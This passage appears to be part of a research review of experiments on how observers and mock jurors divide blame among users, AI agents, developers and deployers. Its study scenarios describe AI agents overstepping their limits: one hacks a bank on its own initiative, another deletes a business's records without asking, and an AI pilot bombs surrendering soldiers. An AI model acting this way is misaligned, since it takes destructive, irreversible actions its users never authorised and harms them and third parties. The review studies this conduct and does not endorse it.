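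Participants blamed the developer heavily. In the open-goal version, they gave it a blame rating of 82, compared with 68 for the AI and 36 for Brown. They blamed the developer about as much for releasing a system it knew was dangerous (78) as for not checking (82), even though they thought a developer that had seen the test results was much better able to foresee the loss (81 against 62).

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer lowered judgments of the user but not of the AI. Under the open goal, Brown's blame fell from 50 in the second study to 36 here, and the AI's fell from 74 to 68. Only Brown's fall was statistically significant, and only narrowly, since a gap that large would turn up about 4 times in 100 if the developer had made no difference. One fall being significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ, and there was no reliable difference when they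 were compared directly.

The second study is also an imperfect comparison for the fourth, because its story mentions Brown's campaign and the legal proceedings, while the fourth study's stories don't. The first study is a closer match because its story leaves them out too. From the first study to the fourth, Brown's blame fell by about 9 points, from 45 to 36, and the AI's by about 10, from 78 to 68. The published averages and standard deviations imply that a fall as large as Brown's would occur by chance about 17 times in 100, while the AI's fall is just statistically significant. On this comparison, the developer seems to have drawn blame away from both the user and the AI, and no more from the user than from the AI.

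In the open-goal version, Brown also leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping, and the developer states that it expects users to provide continuous, attentive oversight. Participants learned of a careless developer and an inattentive user at the same time, which makes the result harder to interpret. Inattention would probably add to Brown's blame, in which case the developer's carelessness may have had a larger effect than the figures show. But participants may also have found the demand for constant oversight absurd and felt sorry for him. A version with the careless developer and an attentive user would have separated the two effects.

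When Brown had ordered the hacking, his blame stayed at 88 despite the developer's recklessness. Participants put the chance that the loss would have happened without Brown at 24 per cent in the second study and at 59 per cent once they knew about the developer, presumably because a system like that looked dangerous in anybody's hands. Someone who gives a criminal order apparently doesn't become less blameworthy because another user might have done the same. This fits the other studies, where Brown's intentions mattered more to his blame than how necessary he was to the loss.

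### An AI in two parts

The fifth study described the agent to participants as developers often do, as a language model that works out what to do and is connected to tools that do it. The model turned Brown's request into steps, and an "agentic tool" took credentials from users and transferred the money. When Brown gave the order, this description made little difference to blame. Participants rated Brown's blame at 93, the model's at 48 and the tool's at 50.

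With the open goal, Brown's blame fell to 28, the lowest he received for this request in any of the five studies, while the model scored 70 and the tool 79. Unlike the developer's apparent effect, this drop remains in a comparison with the first study, where Brown scored 45. Carro and Lagnado also report that participants saw the AI as less of a cause when it was described as two parts, but their figure for "the AI" is the language model's score alone. Their method section describes averaging the two parts, which gives 73.5 for cause, compared with 79.5 for the undivided AI. The average for blame is 75, compared with 74 before, so describing the parts reduced Brown's blame but barely changed the AI's.

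Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assign each party less responsibility when more parties contribute to an outcome, even when they could give everyone a high score. The parts also add a step between Brown's words and the theft, and people often judge a cause to be weaker when the chain is longer. Sentence order is another possible explanation. The story in the fifth study ends by repeating that Brown didn't ask for a crime, so participants read this just before giving their scores, whereas the story in the second ends with his legal proceedings.

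Brown did exactly the same thing in the first, second and fifth studies, but the blame people assigned him ranged from 28 to 50. How much people blame a user for a loosely worded request probably depends heavily on how the story describes everyone else.

### What an open goal has to do with an unclear instruction

These results compare an agent that obeyed with one that overstepped, so the rise in the agent's blame as the instruction got vaguer doesn't show that people won't excuse an agent for an unclear instruction. By Wang and colleagues' definition, the AI that hacked on Brown's orders violated no boundary, since he had delegated exactly that. Only in the open-goal version did Brown give the AI a task that it then went beyond. When the AI set its own goal, Brown hadn't given it a task.

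To find out whether unclear words excuse an agent, researchers would have to compare two agents that overstep in the same way, one after a vague instruction and one after a clear one. In the bank story, the clear instruction might be "generate money quickly by legal means". If participants blamed the AI less when Brown left out "by legal means", the vagueness would have partly excused it. None of the five studies makes this comparison.

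The crime also makes Brown's case a poor match for Ruth's. "Generate money quickly" leaves the means open, but nobody would seriously read it as permission to rob a bank. Ruth's "tidy up the shared folder" is more ambiguous, because many people do count deleting old files as tidying. An agent could therefore plausibly claim to have misread Ruth, but not Brown. The AI's score of 74 shows that people blame an agent for an outrageous choice of means even when the user set no limits. They would probably blame it less for a reasonable wrong guess, but how much less is unknown.

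The stories help even less with the second main question, about broad permissions. Brown always has "standard access" to the AI, and the stories don't specify what he allowed it to reach. The closest thing to a careless setting is his shopping trip, which was paired with the careless developer.

People might also not give a user the benefit of the doubt after an open request, because some users want the misconduct and would rather not say so. Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants watched dice rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some could hand the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or choosing a goal between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. According to a summary of the results by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues in *Framing,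 not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025), 24 per cent were dishonest when they had to write the rules, 52 per cent when they chose the examples and 83 per cent when they only had to set a goal.

Engelmann and colleagues then looked for the reason, with 788 participants who all set a goal on a seven-point slider. Showing people what each setting would make the machine report didn't reduce cheating, but changing the label at the dishonest end from "maximize profit" to "maximize cheating" did. The average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56, and the most common choice changed from the most dishonest setting to the most honest. People who set a goal of "profit" therefore knew, or could easily have known, what they were asking for, and the milder label made them more willing to ask for it.

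Neither experiment measured blame by observers, so any link to Brown's blame score of 50 is a guess. But participants who have met people who say "just get it done" and don't ask how might reasonably suspect the same attitude in a man who wants money "quickly". There is no similar reason to suspect Ruth, who gains nothing from the loss of the lighting plans. If suspicion explains much of Brown's blame, an ordinary user with an unclear request should score well below 50.

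### Experiments that come close

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how the clarity of an instruction, a stated ban, the breadth of an agent's permissions or an approval prompt affects whom observers blame, although several come close.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone while software restricted the responses they could choose from. Those left with a single option felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Users who click "approve" because they have no useful alternative may feel similarly. But the participants were judging themselves, and observers who see only the click may be less forgiving.

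The closest study on permissions is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants used an assistant that attempted 18 actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that overstepped it. Afterwards, they marked each action that had gone through as fine, unwanted or uncertain, and rated how much effort the controls took and how much in control they felt. They were not asked whose fault the unwanted actions were.

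In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read short scenes in which a person gives a robot an unsafe command, and the robot obeys, refuses out of concern for people's safety, or refuses and proposes a safer alternative. Participants then rate the robot's blame on a seven-point scale, but they don't rate the person who gave the command. The scenes vary the robot's response, not the clarity of the command. Nguyen and colleagues ask mock jurors to judge several parties, and vary what each party caused, intended and had a duty to prevent.

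### The experiment that is missing

An experiment could use the story of Ruth's folder. All participants would read that the assistant deleted forty files, including the only copies of Tomasz's plans. Each would also read one of three instructions from Ruth, chosen at random: "tidy up the shared folder", "sort the files into one subfolder per year", or "tidy up the shared folder, but delete nothing". Half of those given each instruction would read that the assistant could change files only in that folder, and the other half that Ruth had given it access to the whole drive. The loss would be the same in all six groups and would always occur inside the folder.

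Varying the user's words and the agent's access separately matters because users distinguish between them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found, through interviews and survey responses, that software practitioners care both whether an action matches what they wanted and whether the agent had permission for it. If the careless version of Ruth both gave vague instructions and granted broad access, an experiment couldn't show which of these people blamed her for.

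Some variations would need groups of their own:

| What changes | What stays the same | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request or specific request | Access, deletions, loss | Whether unclear words excuse the assistant, if its blame is lower after the unclear request |
| Ban on deleting, or no ban | Access, deletions, loss | Whether a typed ban protects the user, and who gets the blame instead |
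| Access to the folder or the whole drive | Instruction, deletions, loss | Whether people blame the user for access that played no part in the loss |
| Ruth chose the broad access, or it was the default | Instruction, access, loss | Whether blame for broad permissions falls on the user or the deployer |
| No approval prompt, a vague one ("Finish tidying?"), or one announcing forty deletions | Instruction, access, loss | Whether any click transfers blame to the user, or only an informed one |
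| The assistant noticed that "tidy" might not include deleting, or it didn't | Instruction, access, loss | Whether people blame the mistake or the failure to ask |

The last variation comes from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) quotes a rule from a 1958 summary of American agency law that an agent who should realise an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it. The paper turns this into a test for AI agents. Before the user loses the chance to object, the agent must have checked that each assumption behind an action is true, had the user settle it by answering a question, or told the user about it while the action can still be undone.

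In version (a), where deletion is only one way to read Ruth's request, an assistant that deleted her files without telling her would fail this test, but one that moved them to a recycle bin and told her would pass. If ordinary people judge assistants in the same way, an unclear instruction should excuse an assistant that had no reason to see the ambiguity, but should count against one that saw it and went ahead. The path model leads to the same prediction.

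Before the main experiment, a separate group should read only the instruction, without learning of any loss, and say whether it allows deleting old files. Otherwise, the researchers would rely on their own sense of what is ambiguous, and participants who know the plans are gone may decide in hindsight that Ruth's words were obviously careless. The stories should also avoid words such as "careless" and "malicious". Testing at least one other setting, such as an unwanted purchase, would show whether the results apply beyond deleted files.

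Participants should rate Ruth, the assistant, the deployer, the developer and Tomasz separately for cause and for blame before dividing 100 points among them. They should also say how careful they think Ruth is in general, whether they expected a typed ban to work, and whether they suspect she wanted the files gone. The answers would help distinguish the path model from the culpable control model.

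Blame scores in the bank studies typically had a standard deviation of around 32 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a difference of 13 points, the size of the fall Carro and Lagnado attribute to the developer, takes about 100 people per group, so the six basic groups would need about 600. Testing whether a ban protects Ruth less when she has given broad access would take about twice as many, because that question compares two differences, each with its own margin of error.

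## Experiments that compare blame for machines and for humans

Readers in a study by Carro and Lagnado blamed a person far more than an AI for carrying out the same order to rob a bank. Psychologists had made such comparisons for years before AI agents came into everyday use, mostly with self-driving cars but also with military aircraft, hospital systems and hiring software. The results seem contradictory, with people blaming a machine more than a human for the same mistake in some experiments, less in others, and about equally in the rest.

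Part of the confusion is that the experiments address separate questions. How harshly people judge a machine, compared with a person in its place, doesn't determine whether the machine's involvement reduces the blame on the human using it. Somebody might blame Ruth's assistant more than an office junior who had deleted the same forty files, and still blame Ruth just as much.

### When the human and the machine both fail

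*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver, who steered, and a standby driver, who was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, only the standby driver made a mistake, by steering a car that was on a safe course into the pedestrian (a wrong swerve). In others, both drivers made mistakes, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing (a missed rescue).

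Participants read about both crashes and rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death. In some versions they rated the company that designed the car instead of the car, and Awad and colleagues pooled the ratings of car and company. After a wrong swerve, the driver at fault scored 64 points higher than the blameless one in a study of 786 people, and 58 points higher in a follow-up. Whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. After a missed rescue, the machine scored about 17 points lower than the human in both studies.

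Sharing a car with a human seems to have lowered the machine's blame score. After a missed rescue, two machines sharing a car averaged 68, while a machine that behaved identically but shared the car with a human scored 57 as the main driver and 53 on standby. Each driver was rated separately, so the drop did not come from dividing a fixed amount of blame between them.

The gap was much smaller in more realistic conditions. It was 11 points when 375 people read the story as a mock newspaper article, and 3 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans did. A fall from 11 to 3 is too large to be chance and may reflect differences in who took part. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries would be too lenient towards car makers and that national safety rules may be needed. Their national sample only weakly supports this. The driver got more blame in 33 of its 40 demographic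 subgroups, but participants blamed the car almost as much as the driver (66 against 69).

Having the last chance to act made little difference. After a missed rescue, the standby driver scored between 7 points less and 2 points more than the main driver, depending on the study. This is some evidence against what the causal-chain research suggested about version (d), that people would blame Ruth as the last human to choose.

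*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) explains why blaming a standby human can also be unfair. People who supervise automation for long periods lose track of what is happening around them because they pick up a phone or their minds wander. They need time to recover, and a sudden failure doesn't give them any. Blaming them is a small-scale example of Elish's crumple zone.

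### When only one party can be at fault

Other experiments removed the second driver. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) described crashes caused by one driver's mistake, and each participant judged only humans or only machines. The mistakes happened in simple situations, complex ones and, in the larger of two studies, novel ones, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. The researchers expected people to blame machines less in novel situations, which machines handled badly at the time.

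Participants blamed both human and machine drivers less when the situation was harder. In the larger study (317 participants), average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed machines slightly more than humans overall, including in novel situations, but the difference was inconclusive in the simple situations of the larger study.

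Participants thought the machine more likely than the human to make a mistake, and they rated identical situations as harder for it. This is evidence against the explanation that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better and are disappointed when they don't. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while doubting that they can meet it. As partial support, they note that participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, though trust accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in blame.

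The largest of these experiments found that the difference can disappear as people learn more. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, told 2,647 people that a taxi had hit another car at a busy junction and injured its driver. The taxi was either driven by a human or self-driving, and the description deliberately left the cause unclear. At first, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the human, 64 to 60. They then read five pieces of evidence on whether the human driver or self-driving car hit the other car intentionally, wanted to, could foresee the crash, was good at driving and had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 73, and the difference disappeared.

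The extra blame for machines may therefore be a first guess that people make when they know little. Of the five pieces of evidence, an effort to prevent the crash had one of the largest effects, lowering blame for both humans and machines. Evidence of intention raised blame by about 12 points for the human and 6 for the car.

Participants also rated the other people and companies connected with the crash. The taxi company scored 68 when the car drove itself and 35 when it employed a human driver. The self-driving car's programmer scored 71 and its manufacturer 66, while the human driver's instructor scored only 21. So participants blamed the people who built and operated the car as well as the car itself. The injured driver also scored slightly higher when a machine was involved, 26 against 21, perhaps because participants assumed a machine was less likely to have caused the crash.

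Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied humans and machines that act independently, with neither supervising the other. Across three studies with 628 people and stories from driving, medicine and military operations, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

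That symmetry is hard to reconcile with the missed rescues, where the machine was blamed less than the human. The most likely reason is the set-up. Two independent parties can each be judged on their own conduct, but drivers who share a car are responsible for the same steering wheel, and people may feel that a human who could have turned it had the greater duty to do so.

### When a human sends the machine

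Kneer and Christen's study is closer to the position of a user who delegates a task than shared driving is, although its story is about a war crime. General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy's metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for others it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The pilot went beyond the target the general named, which amounts to a boundary violation.

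The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, rated the moral responsibility of both the pilot and the general on a scale from 1 to 7. They thought the bombing equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, and the difference was about twice as large in Germany as in the United States. Still, the AI's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall, but not reliably so in Japan. Apparently, few people found it absurd to hold a machine morally responsible.

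By contrast, participants in all three countries held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods. In the United States and Germany, his rating was clearly above the midpoint only when he had sent the AI. The average rating for the pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, so some of the responsibility a human pilot would have carried seems to have passed to the general.

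In their discussion, Kneer and Christen nevertheless write that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems. Their results support this only in a limited sense. Participants held the general who sent the AI less responsible than Woods, the human who dropped the bombs himself, so the AI took on some responsibility that would otherwise have fallen on a person. But they held that general no less responsible than a general who had sent a human.

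The experiment provides little evidence about Danaher's retribution gap because it didn't measure punishment. Kneer and Christen mention an earlier experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which people who delegated to machines escaped punishment more easily than people who delegated to humans. Both results can be right, since calling someone responsible on a questionnaire is different from punishing them.

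### Machines that advise, and machines with personalities

People will hold an AI responsible even when it only gives advice. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) described a driver with an AI assistant that gave warnings by either speaking or vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash. The 746 participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible, on a scale from -100 to 100.

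When there was a crash, participants rated an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and its driver 28 points less responsible. They still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant. When there was no crash, they gave the active assistant about as much credit as the driver, so they were more willing to praise it than to blame it. Yet they mostly described the assistant as a tool. Whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference.

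Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people the crash story with an ordinary warning system in place of the AI. People didn't rate this system as more responsible when it was active, which is good evidence that the AI label affected how they saw the machine. The evidence that the label also reduced the driver's responsibility is weaker, because the driver's score still fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was active. The researchers counted this as no effect in their main test, but they estimated that the fall was probably between 6 and 29 points. An active device may therefore reduce a driver's responsibility a little even if it isn't AI.

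People also blame a machine more when it seems to have a personality. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) described AI systems that had done something wrong, such as putting high-status people first in the queue for a vaccine. In one experiment, some participants read that the AI was called Tay, was a tall 30-year-old, liked hiking and had a dog. They rated it 3.0 out of 7 for fault, compared with 2.4 among participants who read about a nameless program. They didn't blame its programmer, its developer or the government any less than the other group did, and if anything blamed them slightly more.

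In Joo's other two studies, participants divided 100 per cent of the responsibility. In one experiment with 101 people, they assigned 10 per cent to a humanlike AI and 6 per cent to a plain one, while the company's share was 23 per cent with the humanlike AI and 29 per cent with the plain one. Joo treats this as a sign that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. The evidence is thin, because both differences are statistically significant only if we assume they could go in just one direction. The company's share may also have fallen because participants had to divide a fixed total, since its responsibility did not fall when participants gave separate ratings. None of the three studies asked participants about a user.

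Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), asked about the owner of a machine as well as the machine itself. A farming company relies on a robot called Jarvis to manage its potato fields, and Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite knowing of a 20 per cent risk that it will pollute the groundwater. Each of the 347 participants read about one of three versions of Jarvis. They blamed the simplest version, which had no concept of pollution or human health, much less than the two more capable ones. The most capable version had something like emotions, but this did not increase the blame it received.

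With the more capable robots, participants thought the company less reckless and its decision to use Jarvis less wrong. Kneer and Stuart conclude that blame shifts from the user to a sophisticated AI, but the fall in blame for the company narrowly missed statistical significance. A less worrying possibility is that participants were judging how careful the company was rather than excusing it, since putting a machine that can't understand pollution in charge of fertiliser is more careless than choosing a better one.

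### Software that makes decisions about people

Experiments with office software have found smaller differences in blame between machines and humans than experiments with cars and aircraft. In Lima and colleagues' bail experiments, AI and humans got about equal blame. Each participant read eight cases based on real defendants, four with a human and four with an AI, in random order. People who see both may try to treat them consistently. Blame was also among the judgments participants agreed with least, for both AI and humans, which left little room for a difference.

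The experiment with advisers can't show whether the AI reduced the blame on the human who relied on it, because participants rated only the adviser, not the judge. The judge followed the advice in every case and is the person whose position most resembles a user's.

Three later studies with 1,153 people, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), did include the people around the system. They described software that rejects a job applicant or wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority. Participants rated the AI, its developer and its "user", which was the firm or hospital using the system and so is closer to a deployer than to somebody like Ruth. They blamed the developer and the firm or hospital heavily. When the software gave an openly discriminatory reason, such as the applicant being a woman, they blamed the developer most of all, and blame for the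 AI hardly changed.

Whether people thought a machine could be blamed at all predicted how much they blamed the AI. The researchers sorted participants' written explanations into categories. Those who pointed to the machine's part in the decision blamed it about as much as they blamed the developer and the hospital or firm, while those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it almost no blame. This evidence is partly circular, because participants wrote the explanations to justify scores they had just given. But it shows that an average blame score for an AI can hide two groups with opposite views.

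Participants who blamed the machine blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did, and blamed the hospital or firm about as much. That counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of blame to hand out.

A more recent hospital study, *In the loop, out of sync* (an abstract for a 2026 conference), varied how closely a human controls an AI triage system that misclassifies a patient, who then dies. In one version, a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions. In another, she could intervene when necessary. In a third, nobody controlled the system once it was running. The 260 participants judged the nurse about the same in the first two versions but very differently in the third. Their ratings of the IT staff who designed the system and of the hospital's board also changed, but their rating of the AI did not.

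A second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the hospital had designed the arrangement. In the poor version, the system didn't reliably follow the reasons that staff would consider decisive, and its behaviour couldn't be traced to anybody who understood it. The poor design clearly changed the ratings for the IT staff and the board, but not for the nurse. So a badly designed system can bring more blame on those who chose it without reducing the blame on the person who operates it.

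### Why the results disagree

The table sets out the experiments that put a human and a machine in the same position, or rated them in the same story.

| Experiment | Who did wrong | Who judged | Setting | Blame for the machine, compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | One driver or both | The same people rated both drivers | Shared car | Equal when one failed, lower when both did |
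| Franklin and colleagues | One driver | Separate groups | Car | Slightly higher |
| Stojilović and colleagues | One driver, cause unclear | Separate groups | Car | Slightly higher at first, then equal |
| Meier and colleagues | Either of two independent parties | The same people rated both parties | Driving, medicine, military | Equal |
| Kneer and Christen | The pilot | Separate groups | Military aircraft | Lower, and higher for the general |
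| Lima and colleagues | An adviser or decision-maker | The same people saw both kinds | Bail software | Equal |
| Carro and Lagnado | The hacker | Separate groups | Bank software | Lower |

Whether another human was involved explains much of the difference between these results. In the single-car stories, no other human could have prevented the crash, and people blamed the machine at least as much as a human driver. The machine got less blame when a human also failed to prevent the crash, when a general had sent the aircraft, and when a user had ordered the theft. People seem to prefer to blame a human when they can. The bail experiments don't fit this pattern neatly, since the AI adviser had a human judge above it and still got as much blame as a human adviser. But blame was low for everybody in those experiments, so a small difference would have been hard to see.

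The kind of wrong also matters. A crash is a failure of skill, while bombing prisoners and robbing a bank are deliberate acts. The path model predicts that people will ask about the reasons for deliberate acts, and a human's bad reasons may seem worse than a machine's. That fits the lower scores for the AI pilot and the AI hacker, as does a result from Stojilović and colleagues, who found that evidence of intention raised blame twice as much for a human driver as for a car.

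Having separate groups judge the human and the machine is a weaker explanation for why the studies disagree. A person who rates only machines may give 60 to mean "a lot, for a car", while someone who rates a human and a machine together has to use one scale for both. This could hide or exaggerate a difference, but it doesn't predict the direction. Separate groups blamed the machine more than the human in the car studies and less in the military and bank studies.

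How researchers describe a machine may affect blame more than whether it is a robot or software, though none of these experiments gave a robot and a piece of software the same job. Joo's participants blamed a program more when it was described as having a name and a dog, and Kneer and Stuart's blamed a robot more when it was described as understanding what pollution was. In Longin and colleagues' study, giving the assistant a voice did not change how participants assigned blame. People's beliefs about what a machine understands probably matter more than whether it has a body or a voice.

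Finally, the participants differ. Some people reject the idea of blaming software, and a sample with more of them will give machines a lower average blame score. Awad and colleagues began collecting their data in 2017, when few participants could have shared control of anything with an AI. Today's participants may judge differently after years of using AI themselves, so the older scores are better evidence of which facts matter to people than of how much blame a machine would get now.

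### What carries over to an agent acting for a user

The wrong swerve, in which the car overrides a human who was on the right course, best matches version (c), in which Ruth forbids deletion and the assistant deletes anyway. Awad and colleagues identify this as the only case in which the car gets more blame than the human. The assistant should therefore get most of the blame from readers who think Ruth did nothing wrong. To readers who think she should have switched deletion off, it looks like a missed rescue, in which both parties failed.

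Version (d) is a missed rescue on almost any reading, because the assistant proposed a bad deletion and Ruth let it through. The car experiments suggest that her failure would reduce the assistant's blame, though perhaps only by a few points. The hospital experiment suggests that her approval may matter less than companies suppose. If people judge a nurse who must authorise a decision much like one who could have stopped it, they might judge Ruth about the same whether she approved the deletions or watched them happen without stopping them.

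The result about the general is the most useful for versions (a) and (b). Carro and Lagnado's comparison suggested that people assign a user some blame simply for setting an AI to work, and the aircraft story, which uses a human delegate as the comparison, suggests the same. If the result carries over, people would hold Ruth more responsible when an AI deletes the files than when a junior colleague does after the same request. But an army expects a general to answer for his troops, and this one had sent out a weapon. Asking software to tidy a folder is much more innocent, so the effect on Ruth could be far smaller.

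The findings about companies apply less well to AI assistants. When Stojilović and colleagues' participants gave the taxi company 68, the car was empty, so there was no user to share the blame. An assistant nearly always has a user, and people's preference for blaming a human could work in the deployer's favour. The stakes differ too. Stojilović and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, particularly when the outcome was severe, and losing lighting plans is far less severe than a death.

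None of these experiments varied the user's instruction or permissions. The car experiments also rely on a shared expectation that a standby driver must watch the road, which is why doing nothing counts as a mistake. People don't agree on how closely a user must watch an AI assistant doing office work, so some may not treat Ruth's inattention as a failure.

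## Mock jurors: where the agent's share of fault goes

Most of the experiments described so far let participants blame the machine, but a court doesn't let jurors do that. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and a jury has to divide the fault for a loss among people and companies. Any share that jurors would like to give the machine goes instead to the company, which then pays for what its product did, to the user, who owes more, or to the victim, who recovers less.

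Real verdicts don't show which of these happens, because the AI system is never listed on the verdict form. So Nguyen and colleagues asked people to divide the fault twice, first with the AI system on the list and then without it. They call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

### A shared server and a vague request

The researchers recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each acted as a juror in two of four invented lawsuits. Every lawsuit concerned a $100,000 loss and involved a victim, a user and a company that both developed and deployed the AI system. In one, a scammer uses a fan's fake recordings of an influencer's voice. In another, a man with a kidney condition fasts on a friend's advice and follows a diet plan the friend got from an AI system. In a third, a system memorises an unpublished novel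 that an editor uploaded, and other users then extract long passages of the novel.

The data-loss case is the only one in which an agent oversteps its task. Mr V owns an online electronics shop and Mr U owns a restaurant. To save money, Mr V proposes that their businesses share a server. He sets it up, promises to manage it, and stores both businesses' data there without clear labels. He ignores two emails from the server provider recommending labels and its free backup feature. Later, Mr U gives the server password to an AI system and asks it to "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" without mentioning that the server also holds Mr V's data. The system finds that the server is full, assumes that a restaurant has no use for order records more than a week old, and deletes them without asking, though most of them belong to Mr V.

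Mr U's request is as vague as Ruth's in version (a), and his password, like her settings in version (b), opens far more than his own files. The case therefore can't separate people's views of vague wording from their views of broad access. The victim in Mr U's case also created the shared access himself and ignored two warnings, whereas Tomasz, the victim in Ruth's case, only failed to keep a second copy of his plans.

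The researchers wrote each case to produce particular shares of fault, because they also wanted to test legal rules that take effect at certain percentages. In the data-loss case, they aimed for about 50 per cent for Mr V and 25 per cent each for Mr U and the company. Before dividing the fault, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. A one-line statement beside each question gave the intended answer. According to one statement, the company had no duty to check who owned the data on the server. According to another, the company could easily have made its system ask before deleting anything, but no statement addressed whether it had a duty to do so.

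When the AI system was not on the list, participants gave Mr V 41 per cent of the fault on average. That is a lot for a man whose files somebody else's agent deleted, but the story portrays him as unusually careless, and the one-line statements remind participants of this. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much fault people would assign to an ordinary victim like Tomasz.

The participants also weren't representative of American jurors. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a test on the legal meaning of fault. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up. Those who finished typically took 48 minutes, and the researchers rejected nine for apparently using AI to answer.

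### Who blamed the AI system

In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants whose answers on both cases passed a check gave the AI system some fault in at least one case, or 36 per cent. Counting each juror's answers on each case as a separate judgment, 97 of 389 judgments blamed the AI. The proportion varied greatly between cases:

| Case | Did the AI system contribute to the harm? | Judgments that gave it some fault |
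|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | Yes, it revealed the text | 39.6% |
| Data loss | Yes, it deleted the files | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | No evidence that the scammer used its recording | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | No, its diet was safe and the fasting did the damage | 9.5% |

In the two cases at the top, the AI system itself did something harmful. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as cases in which the deployer contributed to the harm, but the deployer contributed through what its system did. The simplest explanation for the pattern is that people blame an AI system when it has caused damage.

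Even so, mock jurors assigned no fault to a system that had deleted a business's records without asking in more than 60 per cent of their judgments on the data-loss case. Carro and Lagnado's participants, by contrast, gave the AI an average blame score of 74 out of 100 when it robbed a bank on its own initiative. The bank robbery was a crime, and participants could blame the AI without taking points from anybody else. The mock jurors had also just learned a legal test based on what a reasonably careful party would do, and some may have thought software can't be careful or careless.

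The jurors' written explanations suggest that some of those who blamed the AI saw it as a party in its own right and others saw it as an extension of its maker. One juror gave the system 65 per cent of the fault in the data-loss case "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate fault, reasoning that it wasn't directly involved. Another gave the system 35 per cent but noted that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". The two might have agreed that the assistant should have asked first and still assigned the fault to different parties.

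At the end, participants rated the ability of the AI systems they use to plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. These ratings barely predicted how much fault they had given the AI (rank correlations of 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, neither reliably different from zero). This is evidence against the idea that people blame a machine more when it seems to have a mind. The evidence is weak because the questions were about everyday chatbots rather than the system in the story, and because two-thirds of participants gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about feelings, which left little variation to correlate with blame.

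### Measuring a leak

In the second round, the researchers told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault. Participants then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer and the user. They could see their earlier answers.

Whether blame has leaked depends on where the AI's share ought to have gone. Nguyen and colleagues use two standards. Under the absolute standard, the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, and any increase for the victim or the user counts as leakage:

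absolute leakage = (victim's new share − victim's old share) + (user's new share − user's old share)

Under the proportional standard, the AI's share disappears and the others keep their relative sizes. Each party's expected share is then:

expected share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's share)

Proportional leakage is how much the victim's and user's combined new share exceeds their combined expected share. It always equals how much the deployer's new share falls below its expected share.

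Three jurors happened to divide the fault identically in the first round of the leaked-manuscript case, with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. Under the absolute standard, the shares should become 10, 55 and 35. Under the proportional standard, they should become about 12, 47 and 41. The jurors, whom the researchers call P167, P099 and P033, answered differently:

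| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

P167 gave the AI's whole share to the company. P099 spread it in proportion, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". P033's answer is harder to describe as a leak, because the victim and the user gained 25 points between them but the AI had only had 15, and the other 10 came from the company's own share. P033 seems to have reconsidered the case and decided that the company was less at fault.

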